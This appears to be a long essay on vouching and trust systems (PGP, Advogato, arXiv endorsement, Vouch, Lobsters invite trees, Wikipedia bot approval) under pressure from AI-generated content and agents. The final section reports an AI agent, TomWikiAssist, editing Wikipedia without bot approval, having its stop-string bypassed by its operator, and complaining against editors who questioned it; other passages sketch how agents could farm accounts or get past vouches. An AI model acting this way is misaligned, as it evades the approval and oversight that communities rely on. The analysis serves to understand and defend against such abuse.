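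By signing Ana's key, Ben therefore vouches only for her identity, not for how carefully she signs other people's keys. Each PGP user separately and privately rates other people as signers, for example as fully trusted, marginally trusted or untrusted. PGP accepts a key with one signature from a fully trusted signer, or with several from marginally trusted ones. In the 1990s the default was two marginal signers, with chains of at most four steps, according to *PGP Web of Trust Statistics*.

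Suppose Dev has met only Ben and rates him as a fully trusted signer. Ben has signed Ana's key, so Dev's program accepts it. Ana has signed Cho's key, but Dev's program won't accept it until Dev also rates Ana as a trusted signer, and Dev has never met her. Mistakes are also more likely in longer chains. If each signer checks properly 95% of the time, all four signers in a chain do so only 81% of the time.

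Most PGP users never joined the web of trust. *PGP Web of Trust Statistics* found that in January 1996 only about a third of keys had a signature from any other key, and a sixth had two or more, so at most a sixth could have qualified through two marginal signers. The largest group in which signatures connected every key to every other had 3,100 keys, up from 2,047 at an earlier count. These figures are thirty years old and describe enthusiasts, but meeting strangers and checking their passports is no easier now.

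Debian uses key signatures to establish who an applicant is. People who want to become Debian developers need existing developers to sign their keys. They also have to show that they have the skills and know the project's rules, which someone else judges separately.

### The flood of junk signatures in 2019

PGP users shared their keys through public servers, which also stored the signatures on those keys. Anyone could add a signature to anyone else's key without the owner's approval, and the servers did not delete signatures once they had accepted them.

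In the last week of June 2019, attackers used this to attach huge numbers of junk signatures to the keys of two well-known PGP developers, Robert J. Hansen and Daniel Kahn Gillmor. Hansen warned in *SKS Keyserver network attack* that importing one of these keys would very likely break a vulnerable installation in ways that were hard to diagnose. According to Sophos' *OpenPGP experts targeted by long feared poisoning attack* (2019), Hansen had suspects in mind, but nobody had established who was responsible.

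The weakness was old. Gillmor writes in *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding* that someone had put about 5,000 junk signatures on the key of Werner Koch, another PGP developer, more than a year earlier, and that tools for this kind of abuse had been public for years.

These signatures could do harm without being trusted, because a program that followed the trust rules had to read them before it could disregard them. The attackers needed almost no resources, and the victims couldn't refuse or remove the signatures.

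*OpenPGP flooding attack mitigations* (2019) advised people to stop using the key servers and publish keys through their email domain's website instead. That works, but it means trusting whoever runs the domain. GnuPG, the most widely used free version of PGP, soon began to ignore other people's signatures when it fetched keys from the servers, which cut most users off from the web of trust.

Careless signatures were harder to notice. Suppose Ben signs a key at a party after barely glancing at a forged passport. Years later, Dev relies on that key and may never find out about the forgery. If Dev does find out, Dev can stop trusting Ben's signatures, but that rating is private, so everyone else goes on trusting them. Ben loses no privileges, and nobody counts his mistakes. People who signed carefully did so out of conscience or pride.

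### Advogato limits how much trust each member can pass on

Raph Levien opened Advogato in 1999, partly to test his research on trust. Members certified each other at three levels. An Apprentice had contributed something to free software and was still learning, a Journeyer was an ordinary working developer, and a Master did substantial work on an important project. Anyone without a certification was an Observer.

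The software didn't count certificates. It started from a few seed members, well-known developers whom Levien had chosen, and let trust flow outwards from them:

1. It gave each account a capacity, which was large for the seeds and shrank with every step away from them.
2. An account that received trust used one unit to get itself accepted and could pass on the rest to people it had certified.
3. The software did this once for each level, using only certificates at that level or above. A member's rank was the highest level at which they were accepted.

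Suppose an attacker persuades a member with a capacity of 12 to certify a fake account. The member uses one unit, leaving at most 11 for the attacker's accounts, so at most 11 of those accounts get in. If the attacker fools five such members and 20 more with a capacity of 2 each, at most 5 × 11 + 20 × 1 = 75 fake accounts get in, even if the attacker has opened a million. Advogato promised this attack resistance, which follows from the same maximum-flow reasoning that protected Ana's view of Rex.

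The guarantee limits the number of bad accounts, assuming that most members don't certify them, but it doesn't make the certificates accurate. Members complained that others gave high ranks too freely to friends or to people whose opinions they liked, and they faced no penalty for doing so. A rank also combined skill, commitment and the importance of someone's project, so two members could disagree in good faith about the same developer.

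Certification kept most outsiders from posting articles, but Observers could still keep diaries on the site, and in later years spammers used them for advertising. Advogato has since closed. The site was a weak test of the method because an attacker who defeated it could only gain an article on a small website. An attacker willing to spend 28 months on xz would have tried harder and earned a Master certificate legitimately.

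### What an arXiv endorser vouches for

arXiv is a site where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Since long before AI models could write papers, it has required some newcomers to find an endorser, an established author who vouches for them in their subject. The endorser should know the person or see the paper. arXiv tells endorsers that they needn't read it in detail or check whether it is correct, only whether it belongs in the subject and whether the author knows the basics of the field. One endorsement is enough.

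Until January 2026, most people at universities could submit to arXiv without asking anyone for an endorsement, because an academic email address counted as one. On 21 January, arXiv began requiring first-time submitters to get an endorsement from an established author in their field, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the aim was mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish, and that AI had generated a large fraction of the fraudulent submissions. Some authors can still qualify automatically. In mathematics, for instance, an author may qualify with an institutional address and a claim to a paper that a co-author has already submitted (*Math Endorsement*).

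The old rule treated a fact about a person's identity, that they worked or studied at a university, as evidence of competence. That presumably worked when a student needed months to write a passable paper. A university email address still shows the affiliation, but it no longer suggests that the person spent months on the paper.

Some endorsers require more than arXiv does. Monperrus, who receives many requests and blames generative AI for the increase, endorses only people who have a LinkedIn profile with a verified identity and send the complete paper, which must then pass an automated AI review. None of these checks shows who or what wrote the paper, and an author can run a similar AI review beforehand and revise until the paper passes.

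Researchers earn the right to endorse by writing a certain number of papers in their field, and arXiv counts only those submitted between three months and five years ago. A person who gets enough thin, AI-written papers past the moderators could therefore vouch for others. arXiv can suspend an endorser or revoke an endorsement, which PGP had no way of doing. But endorsements are private between the endorser and arXiv's administrators, so other researchers can't see who has endorsed carelessly.

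### Two papers a month

In October arXiv began limiting submitters to two papers per calendar month, regardless of reputation. Submissions had generated almost 9,000 support tickets in September. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) called the limit a stopgap and explained that people used to be able to produce papers only so fast, so moderators only had to restrain the few who far exceeded that pace.

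| Month | Submissions |
| --- | --- |
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026, the first month of the cap | 42,152 |

The record October figure comes from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) and is 4.4% above September's. Submissions had grown by just under 3% a month on average over the previous two years, so there's no sign of a slowdown yet, though one month is very little evidence.

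The cap may not have been able to reduce the total much, because most researchers have never written more than two papers a month. If everyone kept to the cap, at least 21,076 different people submitted papers in October. The rule also counts only the papers someone submits personally, including rejected ones (theHigherGeometer, 2026). telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, expects large collaborations to get round the limit by taking turns, which would let ten co-authors submit 20 papers a month between them.

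Submissions reached a record eight months after arXiv tightened endorsement, but these totals don't show whether endorsement has failed. It applies to people entering a subject for the first time, and the totals don't separate them from everyone else. Perhaps the new rule kept out thousands of bad papers while established authors sent in many more. To find out, arXiv would have to compare the number of first-time submitters, and how often moderators rejected their work, before and after January.

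The totals do show that endorsement was not enough. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that "a relatively small proportion of authors" were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up far more than their share of the moderators' time (Gault, 2026). An author who can already submit in a subject doesn't need a new endorsement for later papers in it. In May arXiv had announced one-year bans for people who submit AI slop, and these also apply to established authors.

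The cap also makes endorsement more important than it was in September. When one account could submit many papers, people had little reason to want a second. Now each extra endorsed account allows two more papers a month, and having to find an endorser is one of the few things that makes an extra account hard to get.

### How Vouch works

Open-source projects had the same problem with pull requests. Mitchell Hashimoto, the developer of the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool named Vouch in February 2026. In its documentation, *Vouch* (mitchellh, 2026), he argues that for over 20 years the effort of understanding a program and changing it kept out most unqualified contributors. AI tools have removed that effort, so he wants projects to say explicitly whom they trust.

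A project that uses Vouch keeps a text file of usernames. A plain entry means that someone has vouched for the account, and a minus sign means that someone has denounced it. When an account opens a pull request, the software looks it up in the file. The project can automatically close requests from all accounts that no one has vouched for, or only from accounts that someone has denounced. To add someone, a maintainer writes "vouch" in a comment, and the software updates the file.

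By default, only people with a recognised role in the project can vouch, including those who only sort incoming reports. mitchellh later added an option to name specific people who can vouch. Members who have been vouched for can't vouch for anyone else, as It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* points out. These limits prevent attackers from flooding the file, as happened to the PGP servers, and from using one vouched account to bring in others.

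The check automatically lets through accounts that GitHub labels as bots. An agent running under an ordinary username, as Kai Gritun did, needs a vouch like anyone else. A vouch lets it open pull requests but gives it no oversight powers, so it is reasonable to vouch for someone on thin evidence.

Vouch, which Hashimoto calls experimental, attracted attention quickly. Eleven days after he created the project, it had 3,024 stars and 45 forks. Those figures don't measure how many bad pull requests the tool has stopped or how many good contributors gave up when it closed theirs, and a project deciding whether to adopt it would want to know both.

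### Projects that closed the door

Other projects went further than Hashimoto in the same months. Daniel Stenberg ended curl's bug bounty, which for six years had paid people who found security flaws in the widely used data transfer tool. Steve Ruiz set up automatic closing of every outside pull request to the drawing program tldraw, according to InfoQ's *AI "Vibe Coding" Threatens Open Source as Maintainers Face Crisis* (2026). Jazzband, a group that maintained 84 Python projects, announced that it was shutting down, according to *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop*.

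In February GitHub accommodated such projects by adding settings that let them turn off pull requests or restrict who can open them. *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* reports that the web browser project Ladybird stopped accepting public pull requests on 5 June. In November, *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration* (Gooding, 2026) listed the programming language Rust, the game engine Godot and curl among the projects with stricter rules.

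GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* explains that a contributor gets the credit for a change while the maintainer has to maintain it. That was true before AI, but a contributor used to spend hours on a change before submitting it. At curl, checking a single AI-generated security report took hours, and It's FOSS mentions seven reports arriving within 16 hours.

A complete ban on outside pull requests is easy to enforce, and no agent can get past it by persuasion. But it also prevents maintainers from identifying potential new maintainers by the code they submit. Vouch is milder because a stranger can still contribute if someone on the project agrees.

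### When one project imports another's list

Vouch can also read other projects' lists, so that people who have proved trustworthy in one project don't have to start again in the next. Hashimoto describes the result as a web of trust across many projects. Suppose project A makes a game and vouches for anyone who sounds friendly. It has vouched for 200 accounts, and one operator secretly controls ten of them. Project B, which makes a password manager, has vouched for 40 people its maintainers know, and it now imports A's list.

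| | B before the import | B after the import |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts that can open pull requests | 40 | 240 |
| Accounts the operator controls | 0 | 10 |
| Operator's share | 0% | 4.2% |

B's maintainers have never looked at these ten accounts, so they haven't misjudged any of them. A's vouches meant only that the accounts seemed friendly enough to work on a game. A reviewer at B who sees a vouch may assume that somebody checked whether the account could be trusted near people's passwords. The simulated agents that coded well and reviewed badly exploited the same kind of confusion.

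Suppose one of the ten accounts sends B good patches for a month, and B's maintainers add it to their own list. A's maintainers then discover the operator and remove all ten accounts from theirs. When B's software reads A's updated list, it drops nine of them but keeps the tenth, because B's maintainers have vouched for it directly. If project C imports B's list, it accepts the tenth account too, and nothing in the list tells C's maintainers that the first person to vouch for the account no longer does.

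Importing more lists makes this worse. If each list has a 5% chance of containing an account like these, a project that imports 20 of them has a 64% chance of letting at least one in. The attacker can pick the most careless project.

*Show HN*, by rosslazer, describes an existing program that would spread such errors further. It searches GitHub for Vouch files and merges them into one score per person, giving more weight to vouches from projects with many stars. The planned next step is to let projects use that data to approve contributors automatically. If ten projects had copied an entry from A into their own files, a simple count would give eleven vouches, although only one person had made a judgement. The weighting could also be manipulated, because anyone can inflate a project's stars.

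Mistaken denunciations can spread too. *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) recounts a discussion among 15 maintainers at a Python conference. One of them had suspected a contributor of being an agent, then learned that it was a person. If that maintainer had denounced the contributor in a shared list, every project that imported the list could have closed the person's pull requests unread. Such mistakes are harder to notice than misplaced trust, because a wrongly trusted account produces work that might reveal the error, while a wrongly blocked one has no chance to show that the list is wrong.

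Projects could keep much of the benefit by treating an imported vouch as a recommendation. The software could show a maintainer that A has vouched for the account and when, and leave the decision to the maintainer. Deciding takes a minute or two for each newcomer, far less time than reviewing a bad pull request.

### Are newcomers shut out?

Every system that relies on vouching is hardest on people who don't know anyone. A PGP user in a small town might have had no signer within a day's travel. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher argues that arXiv's endorsement rule puts people outside institutions at a structural disadvantage. The researcher had disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, but arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". The researcher proposes that arXiv let such authors submit provisionally and hold their papers until its staff have looked at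 them. That is fair to the authors, but it would add to the moderators' workload, which the endorsement rule is meant to limit.

In open source, this harms the projects as well. Many maintainers began as strangers who fixed a bug that annoyed them. The maintainers in Wasser's group said that helping such people was part of what kept them going, and that they most missed contact with the person behind the code.

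Hashimoto responds that getting a vouch shouldn't be difficult. In the FAQ that It's FOSS quotes, he says newcomers to his own projects can get one "by simply introducing yourself in an issue" and describing how they would like to contribute. People who then abuse the privilege can expect to be denounced. Other projects can ask for more.

This is a good answer for human beginners. Writing a few sentences about yourself is much easier than finding an arXiv endorser, and it starts the kind of conversation that Wasser's maintainers missed. It would also keep out people who send the same careless patch to many projects and never read the replies.

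Vouch would probably not keep out an agent whose operator wanted it to get in. Kai Gritun's email to Nolan Lawson was already a polite introduction with an offer of help. An account that Hashimoto denounces can return under another name with a new introduction, which a model can write in seconds, so replacing a lost vouch in his projects takes almost no effort. He can accept that because a vouch there gives an account only the chance to have a pull request read.

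## Invite trees: how Lobsters holds inviters to account

An account that Hashimoto denounces can return with a new introduction, and whoever vouched for it loses nothing. Lobsters, a site where programmers share and discuss links, makes returning harder. New users need an invitation from a member, and the site publishes an invite tree showing who invited whom. A banned person who wants to come back must find another member willing to be publicly linked to the new account.

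Joshua Stein opened Lobsters in July 2012, three weeks after Hacker News, a larger site like it, banned him for complaining about its moderation. Peter Bhat Harkins, who posts as pushcx, runs it now. Mazurek's *Lobste.rs* reports that the site passed 20,000 accounts in April 2026.

### From invitation to ban

1. A newcomer asks a member for an invitation. The site's about page, which a commenter quotes in a Hacker News thread copied on frontpage, suggests talking to "someone you recognize from the site". People whose articles have appeared on Lobsters can ask in its chat room.
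2. The member sends the invitation. From then on, the newcomer's profile shows who invited them, and the tree lists the new account under the inviter's.
3. For 70 days, the new account can't invite anyone, flag posts, suggest changes to titles and tags, or submit links to websites that are new to Lobsters.
4. After 70 days, these limits end and the member can invite others.
5. If the account misbehaves, moderators can delete its posts or ban it. A banned member's profile shows who made the decision and why. Moderators can also disable the inviter's invitations or ban the inviter.

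An operator can let fifty accounts age together on Lobsters, as on Discourse, but each account needs an invitation first. The operator's first account could invite the others after 70 days, but the invite tree would then show them all under that account.

Long-standing Lobsters members gain little power over others. Mazurek reports that every member's vote counts equally and that moderators can change a story's rank only by voting. The ability to invite is probably the most important power members gain over time, because it affects who else gets in.

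### What an inviter has to lose

Suppose a member values their account at 300 hours of work, as in the earlier example, and a stranger asks them for an invitation. The member thinks the stranger has a 10% chance of being banned. If moderators also ban the inviter in one out of five such cases, the member loses 0.1 × 0.2 × 300 = 6 hours on average by sending the invitation, which few people would risk for a stranger. For a colleague with a 0.5% chance of a ban, the expected loss is 18 minutes, which is a small favour.

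In *ActivityPub spam, onboarding*, tetrislife proposes an automatic penalty. Each user of a social network would get one invitation and be banned if their invitee turned out to be a spammer. Someone replied that this was "bad in practice" and warned that it could limit a network to a very small group and hurt vulnerable people most.

The limit of one invitation matters a great deal to that proposal. If 1% of invitees become spammers, a member who invites one person has a 1% chance of a ban, while an equally careful member who invites 20 has an 18% chance. Under an automatic rule, the people who do most to help a community grow would therefore face the greatest risk, and Lobsters has at least one member who has invited many others through its chat room. If moderators decide the penalty, they can distinguish bad luck from carelessness, but inviters will find their risk harder to predict.

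A member of Tildes, another invitation-based forum, gives some evidence that the threat works. In *A building block for the trust system*, the member writes that people who persistently invite troublemakers can lose their invitations or their accounts, and that knowing this "made me cautious". This is only one person's experience, and that person may be careful anyway.

Inviters also need to know how their invitees behave. Lobsters' *Comments of people you've invited* (2026), a feature request on the site's code repository, points out that members who feel responsible for inviting well-behaved people can't easily tell whether they have done so. It proposes a page showing the newest posts by a member's invitees.

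pushcx (2026), in *My Accomplishment as a Programmer Is Learning to Copy and Paste*, wants to turn invitations into a kind of mentorship. Inviters would be expected to help the people they invite learn the site's customs. The software would notify them when moderators delete an invitee's story or comment, or take away the invitee's own invitations. Such a warning could reach the inviter while the problem is still a few badly chosen links, when a friendly message might be enough. An agent could learn from such a message too, if its operator lets it keep the advice.

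### Forty accounts from one careless inviter

Imagine that a member named Mia invites ten people without asking many questions. Nine are ordinary programmers, who later invite six friends in total. The tenth is an operator, who waits 70 days and then invites 24 agents under invented names. Mia now has 40 accounts below her in the tree. The operator controls 25 of them, and real people hold the other 15.

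The agents start to promote the operator's products. The table assumes that moderators judge correctly whenever they look at an account.

| Response | Decisions | Operator's accounts banned | Innocent invitees banned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without a tree, ban each account after it misbehaves | 25 | 25, eventually | 0 |
| Review all 40 accounts below Mia | 40 | 25 | 0 |
| Review Mia's ten invitees and ban a bad one's whole branch | 10 | 25 | 0 |
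| Ban everyone below Mia | 1 | 25 | 15 |

An invite tree gives the moderators a list of suspects after a single incident. Without one, they can identify each agent only after it causes an incident, so the site goes through 25 incidents, and they still can't tell whether any agents remain.

Banning everyone below Mia takes one decision, but 15 of the 40 people and agents it removes have done nothing wrong. This is collective punishment, and it would also hurt the site in the long run. A programmer who had written good comments for five years could lose their account because of what a stranger under the same inviter did. People might then hesitate to accept an invitation from anyone they didn't know well.

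Reviewing the ten invitees looks like the best choice here because the operator invited only agents. A more careful operator would also invite five real programmers, who would gladly join without knowing about the agents. Banning the whole branch would then remove those five too, and to spare them, moderators would have to examine all 29 accounts below the operator one by one.

Moderators could instead begin by pausing invitations from everyone below Mia in the tree. That takes one decision and stops the operator from adding more accounts. Innocent members could still read, post and vote while the moderators work out which accounts belong to the operator. Letting those members invite again afterwards would undo most of the harm to them.

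The operator could instead collect one invitation each from 25 unconnected members, so the tree would not show that the accounts are linked. If one member in 20 would invite a polite stranger, the operator would need to write to about 500 members. A model can write 500 friendly emails in minutes, but some of the 475 members who said no might tell each other about the emails.

### The bans of June 2026

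A smaller case shows how moderators use the tree. In June 2026, a user posted on Lobsters about a security flaw in the site instead of reporting it privately, as the site requests. The user had exploited the flaw to collect members' personal data and threatened to publish it. The official reason for the user's ban was "Irresponsible disclosure and threatening users privacy to advertise a startup."

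The administrator also looked at who had invited the user. The inviter, perhaps the user's employer, had used their account only to promote an AI security scanner. The administrator cited this alongside the threats and announced bans on users and website domains.

The invite tree showed within minutes that two accounts with a common commercial interest were connected, though it had not kept either one out. On an open site, moderators might have had to guess the connection from the accounts' writing. The domain bans probably hurt the company more than losing the accounts, because a business can get another username much more easily than it can change its web address.

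This is weaker evidence for holding inviters liable than it may appear, because the inviter had also broken the site's custom that self-promotion should make up less than a quarter of a member's activity. A case involving an inviter with years of helpful comments and one terrible invitee would better test whether moderators punish people for their invitations alone.

### Can a tree keep out AI-written posts?

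Lobsters uses invitations mainly because of spam. In *Streaming*, an archive of notes on public working sessions, pushcx summarises the reason as "huge spam, every week, forever". The same notes, from December 2025, describe a spam bot sending a million requests a day to the story submission page. A bot without an account can slow the site down but can't post.

Written applications are a weaker defence than invitations. In 2025 the operator of a server on the social network Mastodon strongly suspected that a marketing campaign was using a language model to study the server and write a plausible application. The operator had no time to screen such applications regularly, and knew that wrongly rejecting one would shut out a real person. Invitations leave the screening to members, who may already know the people they invite.

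The project's code repository offers a rough comparison. Lobsters is invite-only, but anyone with a GitHub account can propose changes to its software. In April 2026, pushcx, who administers both, noted "a wave of LLM-authored slop pull requests" in the repository. However, people also send pull requests to build up their GitHub profiles, and a link on Lobsters is much less useful for that. The difference between the site and the repository may therefore have as much to do with what contributors gain as with the invitations.

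A tree also doesn't control what members write after they join. Lobsters requires a "vibecoding" tag on stories about using AI tools, and some people who saw a warning about it removed the tag and posted anyway. pushcx changed the software to stop showing the submission form again after such a warning. Over the next three weeks, attempts to dodge the warnings fell from about two a week to about one, though pushcx cautioned that the numbers were too small to be sure. In May, pushcx was also writing an early draft of a guideline for AI-written text.

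Enforcing such a rule requires judging who wrote something, which was also a problem for Stack Overflow. In *Banned on Lobsters*, antonmedv says a moderator banned him over a blog post he had written himself. After someone suggested that an AI had helped with the post, the moderator found a comment on antonmedv's website that seemed to confirm it, but antonmedv says he was being sarcastic. He could still post on Lobsters afterwards, but not link to his blog or GitHub projects.

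This is only his side, and he concedes that a separate complaint about self-promotion was fairer. Even a strict standard of evidence like Stack Exchange's 2023 instruction might not have helped him, because it allowed moderators to act on a voluntary admission, and they could easily mistake a sarcastic admission for a real one.

If moderators punished inviters for cases like this, each mistake would hurt two people. An inviter can check that an invitee is a real programmer with a good reputation, but can hardly predict that someone will misread one of the invitee's jokes. A ban for AI-written text should therefore count against the inviter only if there is a pattern.

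### Can members check the moderators?

People accept liability more easily when they can see the reasons for a decision. Lobsters makes both its moderation log and its code public, and describes publishing the code as part of its commitment to transparency.

Critics in the Hacker News thread on frontpage think this is less open than it sounds. One, Aurornis, finds the site prone to groupthink and claims that moderators banned a user, edited away the user's harmless comment, then described it as something much worse. Another commenter deleted their account because they felt questioning the prevailing politics was unwelcome.

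The claim about editing is somewhat doubtful, because the software has no function for moderators to edit comments. The administrator, pushcx, noted this while working on the code in *What's the over-under on this being vibecoded?* (2026). The administrator can still change comments directly in the database. When pushcx did this to remove invisible characters from two comments and a story, the public log recorded each change. But moderators can delete a comment, and members who read the reason for a ban may then be unable to compare it with what the banned person wrote. An inviter facing a penalty should be able to see the deleted comment, at least privately.

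### Slow growth and narrow membership

Lobsters has gained about four accounts a day since it opened. Gal Nagli's agent registered 500,000 accounts on Moltbook in one run, which would take more than 340 years at Lobsters' pace. Slow growth gives members time to notice a newcomer, but it can leave a site with too few people to be useful. Stein (2023) wrote that Lobsters had not grown into what he hoped, though he was proud of the invite tree. Invitations may have limited the site's growth, but so may its exclusion of business news and most other subjects that attract a large audience.

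This problem is worst in new communities. antonmedv responded to his ban by starting his own link-sharing site, Crow Watch. He planned to make it invite-only to limit spam, but opened registration to everyone at first and said he would close it once enough people had joined. Anyone who planted accounts during that period would have become a founding member, with nobody above them in the tree.

Invitations also favour people who already have connections. When Indie Hackers, a forum for people starting small businesses, announced that it would require invitations, the commenter Flimm objected in *Indie Hackers* that joining might be someone's first step towards meeting others in the field. Members of Tildes had a similar worry in *Brainstorming Trust System Ideas*. One of them wanted the benefits of the Lobsters tree without stifling the forum.

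Lobsters softens its invite requirement by letting strangers introduce themselves in chat. One commenter on Hacker News got in by emailing a member, and thought a Hacker News account was enough to show good faith. Accepting such an account as evidence is fair to newcomers, but an agent can have one too.

### Sold invitations and borrowed accounts

Someone who wants to join badly enough may offer to buy an invitation. Suppose a member values their account at $9,000 and expects a 10% chance of losing it if they sell an invitation to a spammer. Selling would cost them $900 on average, so a $50 offer wouldn't tempt them. But a member who stopped visiting years ago has nothing to lose and might take the $50.

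This could be a serious weakness on an old site. Mazurek warns that the figure of 20,000 accounts overstates the number of active members, so a ban probably no longer matters to many account holders. Lobsters could reduce the danger by suspending invitation rights for anyone who hasn't taken part for a year. Discourse already does something similar with inactive level 3 members.

People sell whole accounts as well. In the Lobsters discussion *Proposing Botwatch* (abnercoimbre), a member named icefox points out that spammers buy accounts that others have farmed, so any vouching system should record the date of each vouch. The date would help moderators treat inviters fairly. If an account behaves well for eight years and then starts advertising pills, the person who invited its original owner bears little responsibility. The same applies to stolen accounts, which Lobsters has also dealt with.

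A trusted member can cause the same confusion without selling anything, by letting an agent use their account. The tree would still show a respected programmer invited by another respected programmer in 2015, but it would at least lead to a real person who could answer for the agent. Fedora and matplotlib had no such person. A community that wanted to admit agents openly could give each one a separate account and place it under its operator in the tree. Members who suspected one agent could then see which others its operator had brought in.

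Invite trees have long been used outside programming. Techdirt's *How Bluesky’s Invite Tree Could Become A Tool* compares the invite tree that the social network Bluesky used during its private beta with those that protected early underground music-sharing communities. Their members exchanged unlicensed music, so a careless invitation probably carried much more legal risk for them than for someone inviting a colleague to discuss databases.

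Nobody has run a controlled comparison of a programming forum with and without an invite tree. Comparing Lobsters with Hacker News wouldn't isolate the tree's effect, because the two differ in size, subject and moderation. A forum could learn more by randomly assigning applicants to join by invitation or through a waiting list. After six months, it could compare how many of each group it had banned and how many were still contributing. Other communities already run the Lobsters software, so they wouldn't have to build the tree themselves.

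## Wikipedia: edit counts, bot approval and elected administrators

English Wikipedia grants privileges in three ways. The software automatically gives some rights to accounts with enough edits. A committee approves bots, which are programs that edit without a person deciding on each change. Editors choose administrators, who can delete pages and block other users. Because one community uses all three methods, they are easier to compare than the rules of two separate sites.

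| | Automatic rights | Bot approval | Adminship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | The software | The Bot Approvals Group | Other editors |
| Main requirement | Effort and waiting | A person who answers for the bot | Other editors' good judgement |
| What the account gains | Creating articles, editing protected pages, voting | Permission for one stated task | Deleting, blocking, granting rights |

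### Ten edits, then 500

Wikipedia grants editing privileges automatically in two steps, according to its user access levels page. An account that is four days old and has made ten edits can create articles, rename pages and edit lightly protected pages. After 30 days and 500 edits, it becomes "extended confirmed" and can edit pages with stronger protection. About 70,000 accounts had reached that level in 2024, compared with 2.4 million at the lower level.

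The privileges Wikipedia grants automatically are mostly for participation. Unlike Stack Overflow, Wikipedia doesn't let anyone delete a page or close a discussion against others' wishes just for reaching a certain count. Even rollback, a button that undoes a run of someone's edits at once, goes only to users who ask for it and show they need it.

If a careful edit takes a person five minutes, 500 edits take about 42 hours. A program making 20 edits a minute, the usual speed limit for Wikipedia's approved bots, would finish in 25 minutes. The 30-day wait is therefore the only real obstacle for an agent. Wikipedia's request for comment on the extended confirmed definition (2025) proposed raising the wait to 90 days, but it was still 30 in spring 2026. A longer wait would delay a banned person who wants to return this month, but not an operator with spare accounts already old enough to qualify.

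Wikipedia can revoke extended confirmed status from someone who earned it through many trivial edits, such as adding and removing the same comma 500 times. This rule wouldn't apply to an agent that corrected 500 real typos, and perhaps it shouldn't, since those corrections improved the encyclopedia. But letting the agent keep the status is a problem because extended confirmed accounts can also vote for administrators.

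### How a bot gets permission

Under Wikipedia's bot policy, a bot's operator should be an editor in good standing with experience of the kind of work the bot will do.

1. The operator opens a separate account, usually with "Bot" at the end of its name. Its user page has to identify the operator's own account prominently.
2. The operator files a public request stating exactly what the bot will do, how often it will run and where other editors agreed that the task was worth doing.
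3. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, whose members have technical skills and the community's approval, usually allows a short trial. The operator checks the trial edits and repairs any mistakes.
4. If the group approves the task, a bureaucrat, an editor trusted to assign such rights, marks the account as a bot. The list of recent changes then hides its edits by default.
5. The operator usually needs a new approval before giving the bot a completely new task.

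After the fourth step, fewer people will look at the bot's edits, which helps explain why the other steps are strict. Any administrator can immediately block an account that runs automated tasks without approval, even if its edits are good. An editor named Headbomb compares approval to a driving licence, which even a skilled driver needs.

A bot's operator can use a pseudonym, but has an established account to lose and is responsible for every edit the bot makes. The operator must also deal with complaints personally, since bot accounts aren't supposed to answer messages about themselves.

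This system doesn't suit AI agents well. A trial is good evidence about a program that does the same thing every time, but an agent's operator can switch to a new model after the trial. The policy allows small changes to a bot without discussion, so the Bot Approvals Group would have to decide whether a new model counts as a small change. Treating the updated agent as a new bot would be safer, but an operator who upgraded every few months would need a trial each time.

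### Bots with power over people's edits

Unsupervised bots generally may not make changes that depend on context. This includes correcting spelling, presumably because a misspelling might be part of a quotation. The policy allows exceptions if the operator can show that the bot will make no errors, or if editors have agreed to tolerate some. Its example of the second case is a bot that reverts vandalism, as ClueBot NG does.

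Wikipedia lets programs hold at least one oversight power, the ability to undo someone's edit. This is reasonable because the consequences of an error are small. If a bot reverts 1,000 edits a day and 1% of them were good, ten people lose a useful edit, but the page's history keeps it and another editor can restore it in moments. If the bot blocked those ten people instead, each would have to wait for an administrator. At 15 minutes per case, administrators would spend two and a half hours a day handling them.

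Other tools leave the decision to a person. Editors also use AI-based programs that detect vandalism and alert human administrators, as Information Age reports.

A bot can hold administrator rights only if its operator is already an administrator, so an approved bot can't give its operator any power over others that the community hasn't already granted. Editors must first agree that the task needs doing. The operator must show the code to any administrator or member of the Bot Approvals Group who asks, and must shut the bot down at the first sign of a mistake. Bots can't vote in administrator elections, so running bots doesn't give anyone extra votes.

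In Lovink and Tkacz's *Critical Point of View*, Stuart Geiger describes an early attempt to get round this, made as a joke. An editor named Tawker entered a bot in a Wikipedia election and argued that any editor with over a thousand edits, human or bot, could run. The bot then posted a complaint of "utter bot abuse". At 20 edits a minute, a bot could meet Tawker's standard in about 50 minutes.

### TomWikiAssist skips the queue

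In the first week of March 2026, an account named TomWikiAssist started writing about AI safety and long-term forecasting. Volunteers who check new articles recognised its style as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. The agent soon admitted that it was built on Claude and ran on OpenClaw, the program many Moltbook agents used. According to ForkLog, an editor named SecretSpectre first noticed the account, and another, Ilyas Lebleu, blocked it for running as an unapproved bot.

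Before the block, an editor had posted a string of characters designed to make Claude stop responding, and the agent stopped replying. Less than a week later, Lebleu asked what the agent had been for. It replied at length the next day and gave the full name of its supposed operator. Another editor posted the string again, but it had no effect. That editor searched the public records of the agent's code and found that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts.

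The agent then wrote a formal-looking complaint on its talk page, accusing the editor of incivility for calling it a "clanker", harassment for using the string, and attacking a private individual by asking who its operator was. It couldn't file the complaint itself, so it asked an uninvolved editor to consider doing so. It then lost access to its talk page too.

In a blog post on 12 March, the agent accepted the block as fair but objected to questions about who controlled it. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes its argument that it had written the articles and that "the edits cited verifiable sources". The agent also said it had been editing "for weeks" before anyone objected. That is hard to reconcile with IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) and The Wikipedian, which both date its first edits to the week when volunteers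 flagged it.

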